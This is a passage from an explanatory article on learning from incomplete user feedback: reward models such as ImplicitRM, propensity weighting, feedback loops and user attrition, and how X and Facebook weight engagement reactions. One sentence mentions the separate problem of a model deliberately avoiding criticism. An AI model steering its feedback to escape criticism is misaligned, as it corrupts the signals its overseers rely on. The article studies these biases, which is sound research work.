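Feedback with both a positive and a negative button is simpler to learn from, because the designer can divide each kind of press by its own propensity and needs no negative counts. This method still depends on good propensity estimates. Saito (2019), in *Asymmetric Tri-training for Debiasing Missing-Not-At-Random Explicit Feedback*, found that results on ratings varied greatly with the choice of propensity model, and that large weights made them unstable.

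### Finding the propensity

A designer can estimate the propensity from the interface, from a separate model, or from a small sample of unbiased feedback. *Bilateral Self-unbiased Learning from Biased Implicit Feedback* (2022) cites examples of each. For an assistant, the designer would get the unbiased sample by asking randomly chosen users, including those who didn't copy the reply, whether it satisfied them. The propensity is then the share of satisfied users who copied the reply.

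Estimating a low propensity takes a large survey. If 286 people answer about conversational replies and 200 are satisfied, about 10 of those 200 will have copied the reply. The estimated propensity is 5%, give or take 1.5 points, which is too rough to divide by. The same survey puts satisfaction at 70%, give or take 3 points, so it already measures average satisfaction well. Propensities are instead useful for training a model on the many replies that the survey didn't cover.

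Without a survey, a designer can try to learn satisfaction and propensity together from the log. Bekker and colleagues explain that this is impossible if both can vary in any way, so they assume that propensity depends on fewer features than satisfaction does. Suppose the chance of copying a satisfying reply depends only on the kind of request. Then if people copy one recipe twice as often as another, the first must satisfy twice as many people. This method estimates relative satisfaction within each kind of request, but estimating the absolute level requires one more assumption.

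Their method alternates between estimating how likely each unlabelled case is to be positive and retraining the satisfaction and propensity models on those estimates. On eight datasets, it ranked cases significantly better overall than methods that assume a constant propensity. But the researchers had created the features that controlled the propensity and identified them for the method. The propensities also ranged from 20% to 80%, well above the 5% for conversational replies.

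Another option is to assume that satisfaction and propensity each follow a logistic curve, a standard formula for turning features into a probability. Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022) do this in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, and prove that the log then determines the two curves but not which is satisfaction and which is propensity. Rejchel and colleagues choose between them by assuming that satisfaction has the larger coefficients, meaning roughly that it varies more with the features. In the copying example only the propensity varies, so this rule would swap the two curves and give the wrong estimates that 60% of people like factual answers and 5% like conversation.

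### ImplicitRM step by step

ImplicitRM, the method that Wang and colleagues developed for AI assistants, also learns satisfaction and propensity together. It works as follows.

1. A language model, which stays fixed, turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers.
2. Two small networks read that list. One predicts satisfaction, *q*, and the other predicts propensity, *e*.
3. Each case gets a probability of belonging to each of four groups: satisfied or not, and acting or not. A copied reply certainly belongs to the satisfied people who acted. An uncopied reply is split among the other three groups (the method also adds a tiny constant for stability):

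   satisfied, did not act: *q*(1 − *e*) ÷ (1 − *qe*)

   dissatisfied, acted: (1 − *q*)*e* ÷ (1 − *qe*)

   dissatisfied, did not act: (1 − *q*)(1 − *e*) ÷ (1 − *qe*)

4. The satisfaction network trains on each case twice, once as satisfied and once as dissatisfied, with these probabilities as weights. The propensity network does the same for acting and not acting.
5. The updated networks produce new probabilities, and the cycle repeats.

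If *q* is the probability that a user is satisfied with a reply, and *e* is the probability that a satisfied user copies it, then a reply that isn't copied can be scored by how likely the user is to be satisfied anyway. This assumes that dissatisfied users never copy. When *q* is 0.7 and *e* is 0.05, an uncopied reply counts as 69% satisfied and 31% dissatisfied. When *e* is 0.6, it counts as only 48% satisfied, because not copying is stronger evidence of dissatisfaction when satisfied users usually copy.

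Wang and colleagues compared the method with 15 others on three public collections of rated responses, hiding most of the ratings during training. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true labels that each reward model's predictions explain.

| Dataset | Silence as disapproval | Best rival method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer (helpfulness) | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback (overall quality) | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
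| PKU-SafeRLHF (severity of harm) | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Existing methods therefore already provided most of the improvement over treating silence as disapproval. On HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, one of those methods also had a smaller average error than ImplicitRM.

The researchers then used several of the reward models to train two assistants to respond safely. With ImplicitRM, the larger assistant responded safely to 93% of the requests in HarmBench, a set of attempts to obtain harmful content. It did so for 84% with the reward model that treated silence as disapproval and 91% with the best competing reward model. An AI judged the responses and counted every refusal as safe, so an assistant that refused everything would have scored 100%.

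### What the unbiasedness theorem leaves open

Wang and colleagues prove that ImplicitRM's training objective is unbiased if the group probabilities are correct. But the method calculates those probabilities from the satisfaction and propensity estimates it is still learning. The theorem therefore doesn't show that training will produce correct estimates.

The log determines only the product of satisfaction and propensity. For conversational replies that product is 0.035, which fits a satisfaction of 0.7 and a propensity of 0.05 as well as it fits the reverse. If the networks start from the correct values, 0.7 and 0.05, then out of 1,000 replies the 35 copied ones count as fully satisfied and the other 965 as 69% satisfied. The average target for the satisfaction network is therefore 0.7, which it already predicts. If the networks start from 0.05 and 0.7, each uncopied reply counts as 1.6%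 satisfied and the average target is 0.05, so again nothing changes. The same happens at 1 and 0.035, where every user is satisfied and 3.5% of them copy.

With many kinds of reply, limits on what the networks can represent may rule out some of these splits, but they can't rule out a swap, because the two networks have the same design and play the same role in the formulas. Bekker and colleagues had already warned that with weights of this form, a model can reduce the loss to zero by classifying every case as positive, even when the propensities are known. They recommend using the weights to learn the propensity, then retraining the satisfaction model with the inverse-propensity loss.

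The experiments didn't test this problem, because Wang and colleagues simulated the implicit feedback. They converted existing ratings to satisfied or dissatisfied, then hid satisfied cases at random until a chosen share remained visible. Every satisfied case had the same chance of appearing in the log, whatever kind of reply it was. That wouldn't hold for real users who copy factual replies but not conversational ones.

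The simulation also weakens one of the paper's conclusions. When the researchers froze the propensity network, R² on HelpSteer fell from 0.31 to 0.22. They took this drop as evidence that propensities differ between cases. But propensities did not differ among satisfied people, so the drop may have come from freezing the network at a poor value. The results show that ImplicitRM can recover hidden positives when satisfied people stay silent at random, but its ability to separate satisfaction from copying habits in real logs remains untested.

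### When silence does carry information

Silence is informative when the person would normally have responded. In the copying example, 30% of people are dissatisfied overall. That share rises to 52% among people who don't copy a factual answer, but only to 31% among those who don't copy a conversational reply. If someone copies 95% of the factual answers they like, there is a 90% chance that a factual answer they don't copy left them dissatisfied.

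Experiments in which people train a software agent by reward and punishment show how much these habits vary. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) reviews work by Loftin and colleagues, who found that some trainers reward correct actions and ignore mistakes, while others do the reverse or hardly respond at all. Experience of training pets affected which strategy people used. Suppose that an agent acts correctly half the time (the numbers are invented):

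| Trainer | Rewards correct actions | Punishes mistakes | Chance that an action was wrong, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly rewards | 80% | 10% | 82% |
| Mostly punishes | 10% | 80% | 18% |
| Rarely responds | 5% | 5% | 50% |

A fixed score for silence would be wrong for at least one of these people. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that Loftin and colleagues avoided this problem by interpreting feedback according to the trainer's strategy instead of treating it as a number. If a trainer has punished nine mistakes in a row, the agent can reasonably take their next silence as approval.

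Designers can also influence what silence means. The 2021 review describes a 2015 experiment in which researchers told some trainers that the agent would take silence as positive feedback and told others that it would take silence as negative. These instructions changed what the trainers meant by staying silent. An assistant could similarly tell people that it will keep using a format unless they object, although silence from users who miss the message might not mean approval.

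The meaning of missing feedback can also change during training. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) argues that people judge an action relative to how the agent currently behaves. A trainer may praise a new skill at first and then praise it less as the agent masters it, which saves the trainer effort. An agent that treats the missing praise as disapproval could abandon a skill it has just learned. The same could happen to an assistant whose users stop thanking it for something they have come to expect.

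These trainers knew they were teaching, whereas most users are trying to get something done. The experiments are stronger evidence that the meaning of silence varies than they are of what a particular user's silence means.

### Show More and Show Less

For Facebook's Show More and Show Less buttons, dropping the cases where users pressed neither button worked better than interpreting them. Meta's *The new AI-powered feature designed to improve Feed for everyone* (2022) explains that someone might press one of these buttons once a month but like or comment on posts every day. Presses are a few orders of magnitude rarer than other interactions. They are also more specific, since people sometimes like a post and then ask to see less of the same kind.

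Facebook's usual method would count a button press as positive and no press as negative. Suppose people see a kind of post 10,000 times, pressing Show More twice and Show Less six times. The model would predict a 0.02% chance of Show More. Predictions for nearly all posts would be close to zero, so they would hardly affect the ranking. Meta's engineers instead trained the model only on presses, with Show More as positive and Show Less as negative. In the example, this model would predict a 25% chance that someone who pressed a button would choose Show More, which is low enough to move the post down.

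Because button presses were scarce, the engineers first trained the model to predict common actions such as likes and shares, then fine-tuned it on the presses. The model combines a description of the person, based on their profile and recent activity, with a description of the post, so it can make predictions for people who have never used the buttons.

Those predictions assume that people who don't press would choose the same way as similar people who do. But annoyed people may be more likely to press than contented ones, as with thumbs buttons, in which case the 25% understates how many people want more of the post. Meta doesn't report how accurate the predictions are for people who never press. It could measure this by asking a random sample of them to choose between the two options.

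### Choosing a remedy

The choice of method depends on which signals the log contains, what the designer knows about how likely users are to give feedback, and whether the system needs a satisfaction rate or only a ranking.

| Situation | Remedy | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| People can give positive or negative feedback | Train on the responses alone, weighted by propensity if known | People who respond differ from those who don't |
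| Only positive actions, and the aim is to predict more of them | Count silence as a weak negative | The model learns habits and exposure as well as taste |
| Only positive actions, and order is enough | Rank observed above unobserved items of the same kind | Propensity varies within a kind |
| Satisfied people all have about the same propensity | Positive-unlabelled learning with a constant *c* | A wrong *c* shifts every estimate |
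| Propensity varies, and surveys have measured it | Inverse-propensity weighting with a floor | Small propensities make training unstable |
| Propensity varies, and nobody has measured it | Learn both together, using survey answers to settle the split | A wrong split can fit the log perfectly |
| Propensity depends on things the log doesn't record | Survey people at random | Few answers |

A designer should start with a modest random survey to find out which of these situations applies. If satisfied people copy factual answers at similar rates across subjects, a constant propensity may be good enough for those answers. If the rates differ, the survey shows which subjects need separate estimates.

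Some signals are too rare to be worth correcting. Even if the propensity were known perfectly, a designer would need about 20,000 conversational replies to measure satisfaction as precisely as with 1,000 factual answers. For conversation, the designer would do better to look for another signal, such as complaints in the next message, or to rely on the survey.

Whichever remedy the designer chooses, they should check the reward model's predictions against held-out survey answers, separately for each kind of reply. A model that accurately predicts which replies users copy could still rate every conversational reply as a failure. This check is best done before using the model to train an assistant, because the assistant's new replies will determine what feedback the next log contains.

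## How missing feedback biases repeated training

The gaps in feedback considered so far came from people who could have responded but didn't. With repeated training, the system's own choices create more gaps, because people can't react to replies they never received, and those who have given up on a service leave no feedback. For example, an assistant that has learned to avoid conversational replies gives fewer of them, so its next log holds even less evidence of whether people like them.

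These gaps make options that the system has stopped trying look worse than they are. They also make the system as a whole look better than it is, because the people it served badly have left. Both errors arise even without the separate problem of a model deliberately avoiding criticism.

### Options dropped after a bad start

Suppose an assistant tries asking a clarifying question before it answers a certain kind of request. The result is +1 if the question helps and −1 if it annoys the user. Both are equally likely, so the true value of asking is 0. The assistant tries asking a second time only if the first result was good.

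| First result | Second result | Chance | Average of the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Not tried | 50% | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | 25% | 0 |
| +1 | +1 | 25% | +1 |

The average estimate is 0.5 × (−1) + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 = −0.25. An estimate that starts too high gets another trial, which tends to bring it down, but one that starts too low stays where it is. If every case got a second trial, the average would be 0.

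This error is easy to miss in aggregate figures. Across 1,000 such options, the log would contain about 750 good results and 750 bad ones, so the feedback would average 0, as it should, even though the system has rejected half of the options with an estimated value of −1.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after the cat that burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too. They showed that learning by repeating what has worked is biased against risky options and new ones. Risky options have more variable results, so they are more likely to start badly enough that the learner stops trying them.

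A system can underestimate an option without dropping it entirely, if it tries the option less after bad early results. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which a learner tries an option twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive but only once more if it is negative. The results are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, yet the expected final average is −0.141, and 59% of learners end up below zero. Ten new results pull a first average of +1 down to an expected 1/6, while a single new result pulls a first average of −1 up only to an expected −2/3.

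More careful statistics help only partly. Denrell also considered learners who start from correct expectations and give small samples less weight. Their estimates are right on average, but more than half of these learners still end up too pessimistic, while a smaller number are too optimistic by a larger margin. The bias fades as results accumulate, but it persists for an option the system has stopped trying, because no new results come in.

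### Learning only from what the system accepts

Computer scientists have studied the same problem under the name "apple tasting", which Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992) introduced in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*. The learner either bites an apple and finds out whether it is rotten, or throws it away and never knows. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a spam filter. People notice spam that reaches their inbox but often don't check blocked mail, so the filter often gets no feedback when it blocks a legitimate message.

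Suppose that exactly one variety of apple is good. If the learner found out whether each apple was good, including those it threw away, it could reject every apple until it made one mistake, on the first good one, and recognise that variety from then on. With one-sided feedback, it finds out only about the apples it tastes, so rejecting everything teaches it nothing, and if the good variety keeps turning up it could make 10,000 mistakes in 10,000 apples. A better plan is to taste each apple with 1% probability until it tastes a good one. The learner can then expect to bite at most about 100 rotten apples and throw away about 100 good ones.

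For *T* apples, the best tasting rate in this example is 1/√*T*, which gives up to about 2√*T* mistakes. Raman and colleagues proved that no method can keep mistakes from growing with √*T* in such cases. If exactly one variety is rotten, the learner can taste everything and make only one mistake. One-sided feedback therefore causes the most mistakes when good options are rare, as when a recommender looks for the few songs in a huge catalogue that one person will love.

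These are worst-case results, in which an opponent chooses the order of the items. A recommender has more control because it picks what to show. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies a version in which the learner chooses which item to judge next.

### Satisfaction rises when dissatisfied people leave

Suppose a service with 1,000 users makes a change that 300 of them dislike. In each round, half of the remaining dissatisfied users quit, and everyone who stays answers a satisfaction survey honestly.

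| Round | Satisfied | Dissatisfied | Measured satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| 2 | 700 | 150 | 82% |
| 3 | 700 | 75 | 90% |

Measured satisfaction rises even though nobody has changed their mind. Correcting for survey nonresponse wouldn't help, since everyone still using the service answered. New users slow the rise but don't stop it. If the service replaces everyone who leaves, and 30% of the newcomers also dislike the change, measured satisfaction still goes from 70% to 80.5% and then 87%.

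Retraining can turn this error in measurement into worse service. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model the number of users in each group as

next round's users = current users × share who stay + new users

where the share who stay falls as the model makes more errors for that group. They simulated two groups of equal size that a single model served equally well at first. By chance, one group lost slightly more people than the other. The next model fitted the larger group a little better, so more of the smaller group left. On most runs, accuracy for the smaller group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds.

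*Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) points out that the overall figures may improve while this happens. Suppose a speech recogniser is right 90% of the time for 900 people and 60% for another 100, or 87% overall. If 80 of the second group leave and accuracy for the remaining 20 falls to 50%, overall accuracy rises to 89%.

Hashimoto and colleagues propose training to reduce the worst errors instead of the average error. This method doesn't require knowing who belongs to which group. Errors below a threshold count as zero, and errors above it count as the square of the excess. With a threshold of 0.5, errors of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 count as 0, 0.04 and 0.16.

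They tested this on autocomplete systems with 1,000 survey responses from online workers. Each person copied out ten tweets, written in either African-American or standard American English, then rated the system and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers used these answers to simulate users leaving. Their method raised median satisfaction with the African-American English tweets from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 70% to 85%, with slightly worse results for the other group. The participants weren't necessarily speakers of the dialect they typed, and nobody actually left. People who submit bad data on purpose can look like a badly served minority, which is a weakness of the method when feedback comes from the public. The method also can't give weight to a group that has already left.

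A short experiment may miss the problem even if it tracks departures. Ma (2024), in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, analyses a service that people continually join and leave. In one example, a new algorithm raises recommendation quality from 0.25 to 0.44 for the people it had served badly and lowers it from 0.75 to 0.70 for everyone else. The model's equations give these results:

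| | Before | During a one-period test | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 0.625 | 0.637 | 0.611 |
| Share of users leaving each period | 14.1% | 13.6% | 14.6% |

The change looks successful on both measures in the test, but the service eventually has 3.5% fewer users. The well-served group is larger and its members tend to stay a long time, so a small increase in their departures takes many periods to show. Ma's model is theoretical and doesn't measure how often real tests go wrong this way.

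### Popularity and exposure

A system can also favour an option because it has shown that option more often. Suppose two songs would each please 20% of listeners. A service plays each one 50 times, and by luck song A gets 12 likes and song B gets 8. If the service then ranks songs by likes and gives A 90 of the next 100 plays, A will get 18 more likes on average and B will get 2. A would then lead by 30 to 10, although listeners like the songs equally. Likes per play are much closer, at 21% and 17%, but B now gets so few plays that its estimated rate will take a long time to rise to 20%.

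Negative feedback also depends on exposure, so a popular item can collect the most dislikes because the most people saw it. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective*, describe this problem at the Chinese retailer JD.com, where a model picks out technical terms on product pages and explains them. Heavily viewed categories such as smartphones get many clicks, likes and dislikes, while niche categories such as ceremonial items get almost none, even when their terms are worth explaining. The researchers therefore group products by exposure and adjust the feedback before turning it into rewards.

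Most of the evidence on how these loops develop over time comes from simulations. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) trained eight kinds of recommender on the early months of real records from 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music service Last.fm. They then simulated two years of choices, retraining the recommenders every month. Each simulated person picked from the recommender's top 20 items with a fixed probability and otherwise chose for themselves. The researchers varied this probability from 0 to 100%.

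The Gini coefficient measures concentration. It is 0 when every item is equally popular and approaches 1 when a few items account for nearly all choices. With one recommender on the Amazon data, it was 0.71 when people ignored the recommendations and 0.95 when they always followed them. Raising the share of choices that followed recommendations from 20% to 80% increased coffee purchases by 36% and cut electrical outlet purchases by 86%. On Last.fm the effect was mild, and one simple recommender made listening less concentrated. So the strength of the feedback loop depends on the recommender and on what people are choosing.

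Its effect on individuals is harder to establish. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) reported that the loop broadened what each person bought. In the 2026 study, people who followed recommendations more did end up with more varied consumption than those who followed them less, but everyone's consumption narrowed over the two years. Some of this narrowing may come from the simulation's assumptions. When people chose for themselves, 80% of their options were items that were already popular or that they had bought before. The simulation also had everyone return on the same days as in the real data, however bad the recommendations were, so it can't show what happens when dissatisfied people leave.

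### Random exploration and logged probabilities

The direct remedy for a bad start is to keep trying options that look poor. Suppose a service makes a million recommendations a day and picks 1% of them at random from 100,000 items. If random picks satisfy 20% of people and ordinary picks satisfy 60%, this exploration means 4,000 fewer satisfying recommendations a day. Each item gets a random showing only once in ten days on average, so collecting 100 showings per item would take nearly three years. Designers therefore do better to explore only plausible options with little data, though they may miss something unexpectedly good. Denrell and March note more generally that whatever protects good options from early rejection also keeps poor ones going longer.

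Exploration can also drive people away. *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) analyses a recommender whose users may leave for good after a recommendation they don't click on. Its example has two types of user and two categories of article. The safe category appeals about equally to both types, while the risky one suits one type well and the other badly. The best plan shows the safe category first and switches to the risky one only after several clicks. The gain over always showing the safe category is tiny in this example, but the principle is sensible because a new user who gets an odd recommendation has little reason to stay.

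Whenever a system chooses at random, it should log the probability of each choice. In the example of the clarifying question, suppose the designer retries a random 10% of the 500 dropped options. This moves the average estimate across all 1,000 options only from −0.25 to −0.225. But because the designer knows the probability was 10%, the 50 retried options can represent all 500. Their new results should average about 0, give or take 0.14, which is clearly inconsistent with the recorded −1. Logging takes little effort, but a designer can't reliably reconstruct unsaved probabilities. They also help little if the system always shows its top choice, since every other option then has a probability of zero.

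### Correcting for an earlier policy

Logged probabilities also let a designer use feedback on an old policy to train or evaluate a new one. This is off-policy correction, and it gives each record the weight

probability of the choice under the new policy ÷ probability under the old policy

Suppose the old policy played song A 80% of the time and song B 20%, and listeners liked A 30% of the time and B 50%. In 1,000 plays, the log has 240 likes for A and 100 for B, a like rate of 34%. The new policy would play each song half the time, so each record of A counts 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625 and each record of B counts 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5. The weighted total is 150 + 250 = 400 likes, or 40%, which is the like rate the new policy would get.

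The formula resembles the propensity weights for silent users, but it uses the probability of the system's choice rather than of the person's response. Like those weights, the correction reduces precision. The 1,000 records above give about as much precision as 640 records collected under the new policy, and the loss is far greater when the two policies differ a lot. If the old policy never played a song, weighting can't replace the missing feedback.

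*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (Matveev, Baikalov et al., 2026) describes a music recommender built this way at the Russian company AI VK. Each song earns a reward of 1 if the person likes it, plus up to 0.1 depending on how much of it the person played. The recommender is trained to increase the total reward over a listening session. It takes into account songs that people looked up themselves, but these don't count as its choices.

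The method trains one model to estimate how likely the earlier recommender was to pick each song, then keeps that model fixed while it trains the new recommender. Errors in those estimates bias the weights. The weights can also grow very large, because the weight for a sequence is the product of the ratios for its songs. If the new recommender is twice as likely as the earlier one to pick each of ten songs, their combined weight is 1,024, so a few sessions could dominate training. Matveev and colleagues therefore use the ratios for only the current song and a limited number of later ones. This leaves some bias but keeps the weights manageable, and it did better than using the current song's ratio alone.

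They evaluated the recommender on a public dataset by combining these weights with a model that predicts listeners' reactions. The resulting estimate is roughly unbiased if either the weights or the model is accurate. By this estimate, the new recommender earned more per session than recommenders trained to predict either the next song or the next song a person would enjoy. A test with live listeners would be stronger evidence, since both the weights and the model could be wrong.

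### Held-out groups and people who have left

Off-policy correction can't recover feedback from people who have left, so the designer has to follow a fixed group from the start. One way is to assign a random 1% of users to keep the old policy for several months, then compare them with an equal number assigned to the new one. The old policy's group shows how many people would have left anyway. The comparison has to include everyone originally assigned, including those who left. In the departure example, 700 of the original 1,000 people are both satisfied and still present in every round, so the satisfied share of the original group stays at 70% while measured satisfaction climbs to 90%.

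People kept on the old policy for comparison miss any real improvements, and a small difference takes a long time to detect if their group is small. The groups may also influence each other. If the new policy makes a song popular, people on the old policy will hear about it, and a model trained on everyone's data will carry the effect into both groups.

Following up with people who quit can show why they left. But if 10% of the 225 people who quit after two rounds answer an email, that gives about 22 replies, enough to reveal a common complaint but too few to estimate accurately how many people share it. Nonresponse bias, the subject of Google's *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, is probably also worse among people who no longer care about the product. A question on the cancellation page reaches more of them, but not those who stop opening the app without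 cancelling.

### Measurements that would reveal each bias

| Bias | What to measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Options dropped too early | New results for a random sample of dropped options | Many would now qualify for regular use |
| Departure of dissatisfied people | Satisfaction and departures among everyone present at the start, by group | Satisfaction rises among current users, but the share of the original group who are satisfied and still present does not |
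| Exposure loop | Approval per showing when the system shows items equally often at random, and concentration after each retraining | Popular items lose most of their lead under equal exposure, while concentration keeps rising |
| Uncorrected change of policy | The new policy's predicted reward from old logs, compared with its reward in a small live test | The prediction is consistently too high or too low |

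The system drops options partly because of bad luck, so their results will usually improve on a retry, but many may still be worse than the options in use. The designer should therefore compare a retried option's new results with the standard for keeping an option, not with its old score. When users can leave, the comparison should run long enough for the mix of users to settle, which takes more than seven periods in Ma's example.

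## Combining signals into one reward

After allowing for missing feedback, a designer still has several signals, and they may disagree. The same post can be likely to draw both likes and reports, but a feed needs a single number to rank it by. The usual method is to predict the probability of each reaction, multiply each probability by a weight, and add the results:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

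Reactions that count against a post have negative weights.

X, formerly Twitter, ranks its For You feed this way. In August 2026 it published much more of the feed's code, this time with the weights, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which quotes TechCrunch. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* walks through that code and explains that X's model makes about sixty predictions for each post and viewer, such as whether the viewer will like the post or mute its author. The table compares some of the August weights, listed by Social Media Today, with the weights Twitter published in 2023, which *Engagement Weight Calculator* reproduces.

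| Predicted reaction | Twitter, 2023 | X, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the author then responds to | 75 | not listed |
| Copying the link | not disclosed | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −74 (with muting) | −43 |
| Mute | −74 (with "not interested") | −59 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

The weight of a reply fell from 27 times that of a like to 10 times. 404 Media reports that X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, said the feed had once favoured replies but no longer did. The weights alone aren't enough to confirm this, because each is multiplied by a probability that also differs between reactions. X also raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts when the author and the viewer follow each other.

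The weights keep changing. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* gives "not interested" a weight of −55.72 in early December 2026, compared with −43.2 in August. The like weight rose to 0.708 over the same period, so the penalty fell from 86 to 79 times the weight of a like. The penalty grew relative to copying a link, which kept its weight of 20. Only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts, since doubling every weight would leave the ranking unchanged.

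### Two posts worked through

Suppose X's model makes these predictions about two posts for one viewer. The probabilities are invented, the weights are those from August, and the other predictions are left out.

| | Weight | Post A: chance | Post A: adds | Post B: chance | Post B: adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.02 | 0.100 |
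| Report | −234 | 0.0001 | −0.023 | 0.001 | −0.234 |
| Score | | | 0.077 | | −0.059 |

Post B is more likely to draw likes and replies, and without the report term it would score 0.175 to A's 0.100. B has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being reported, but that is enough to put it below A.

The formula uses the chance that this particular viewer will report or like the post, not the number of reports or likes, so a report from somebody else doesn't subtract 234 from the post's score. That report can still affect the post in other ways, for example by changing what the model later predicts or by leading moderators to act. Some people divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly claimed that one report cancels 468 likes. *Engagement Weight Calculator* makes the same mistake with the 2023 weights and arrives at 738.

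The large weight on reports mostly makes up for their rarity. On post A, the chance of a report subtracts less than half as much as the chance of a like adds. Because the ratio of the weights is 468, a 0.1 percentage point increase in the chance of a report cancels a 46.8 percentage point increase in the chance of a like.

This makes the ranking sensitive to small errors. If B's true chance of a report is 0.0004 instead of the predicted 0.001, its correct score is 0.081, and it belongs above A. The model was wrong by only 6 reports in 10,000 views. An error of the same size in the chance of a like would have changed the score by only 0.0003.

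Such errors are hard to avoid. Measuring a report rate of 1 in 1,000 to within about 20% takes about 25 reports, or 25,000 views, so for most new posts the model has to estimate the rate from similar posts and viewers. A consistent error is as harmful as a wrong weight. If the model predicts twice as many reports as people make, the effect is the same as doubling the report weight to −468.

### How designers choose the weights

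The simplest starting point is to give rarer reactions more weight. According to Twitter's documentation, quoted in *Engagement Weight Calculator*, the company originally chose weights so that each reaction contributed about equally to the average score. If people like 10% of posts and reply to 1%, a reply gets ten times the weight of a like. This stops common reactions from drowning out rare ones, but it ignores what a reaction reveals about satisfaction, so a misclick would get as much influence as an equally rare complaint.

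A survey can supply the missing information. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, model a system that ranks two items, one of which the user would value more on reflection. If prediction errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the best weight for each reaction is proportional to

difference in its probability between the two items ÷ variance of the prediction error

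Suppose surveys show that people like 12% of the posts they value and 6% of those they don't, and that the model's typical error in predicting likes is 3 percentage points. The formula gives likes a weight of 0.06 ÷ 0.03² = 67. Suppose people also report 0.01% of the posts they value and 0.10% of the others, with a typical error of 0.03 points. Reports then get a weight of 0.0009 ÷ 0.0003² = 10,000, with a minus sign because people report more of the posts they don't value. A report should therefore count about 150 times as much as a like. If the typical error in predicting reports were twice as large, the ratio would fall to about 37. A reaction should get more weight the better it distinguishes posts people value from those they don't, and less weight the larger the model's error in predicting it.

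The researchers tested this on about 70 million web links that people had shared on Facebook, using the "love" reaction as a stand-in for value. Weights that accounted for prediction error produced more of this value than weights that ignored it, and the top links contained less misinformation. The test shows that prediction error matters, but the researchers didn't ask people what they wanted on reflection, so it doesn't show whether the weights served those wishes.

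A designer with enough survey answers can fit the weights directly instead of using the formula, choosing the weights so that the weighted sum of the signals best predicts the answers. Meta's survey model for Reels, which takes engagement predictions as inputs, works similarly.

Neither approach shows what happens after people have used the new ranking for months, so companies also run experiments. Trying three values for each of ten weights would produce 59,049 versions, far more than any company can test, so designers have to use surveys and judgment to choose a few candidates. They then compare these on outcomes such as retention and later satisfaction. As Ma's example showed, a short test can favour a change that eventually drives people away.

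### Who decides

Choosing weights means deciding whether a feed should favour conversation over approval, or how much annoyance to accept in exchange for activity. Milli and colleagues report that product and engineering staff usually make these choices, using experiments, surveys and their own judgment. Twitter's staff adjusted its weights over time to improve what its documentation calls platform metrics, which may not match what users want.

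Users can influence the predictions by what they do, but they don't set the weights. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language, but a list of parameters can still leave out their weights. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) found 30 ranking weights in X's 2025 release, all set to a placeholder of zero. The real values were stored elsewhere, so outsiders could see which reactions X predicted but not how it weighted them.

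The August 2026 release filled much of that gap, but outsiders still can't confirm that X runs the published code. They also can't learn much about the weights' effects from the weights alone. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2023 that doubling a post's score could increase its reach by more or less than a factor of two, depending on how people respond and how the system then adjusts. Only X can run the experiments needed to measure this.

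### The "angry" reaction

It can be hard to decide whether a reaction counts for or against a post. From 2017, Facebook's ranking gave every emoji reaction, including "angry", five times the weight of a like, according to internal documents described in The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (2021). The theory was that reactions showed stronger interest. The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* adds that one employee warned early on that this could favour controversial posts and lead to spam and clickbait.

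*How Facebook Fills the Feed* describes internal research from 2018 that found posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation, low-quality news and abuse. Surveys also showed that people disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts. Facebook reduced the weight of angry reactions, which limited the spread of such material, and eventually set the weight to zero.

The Cato Institute objected to the Post's account because people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so "love" had far more influence on the feed as a whole. But on a post that made many people angry, the angry reactions could still provide most of the score, and those were the posts that worried Facebook's researchers.

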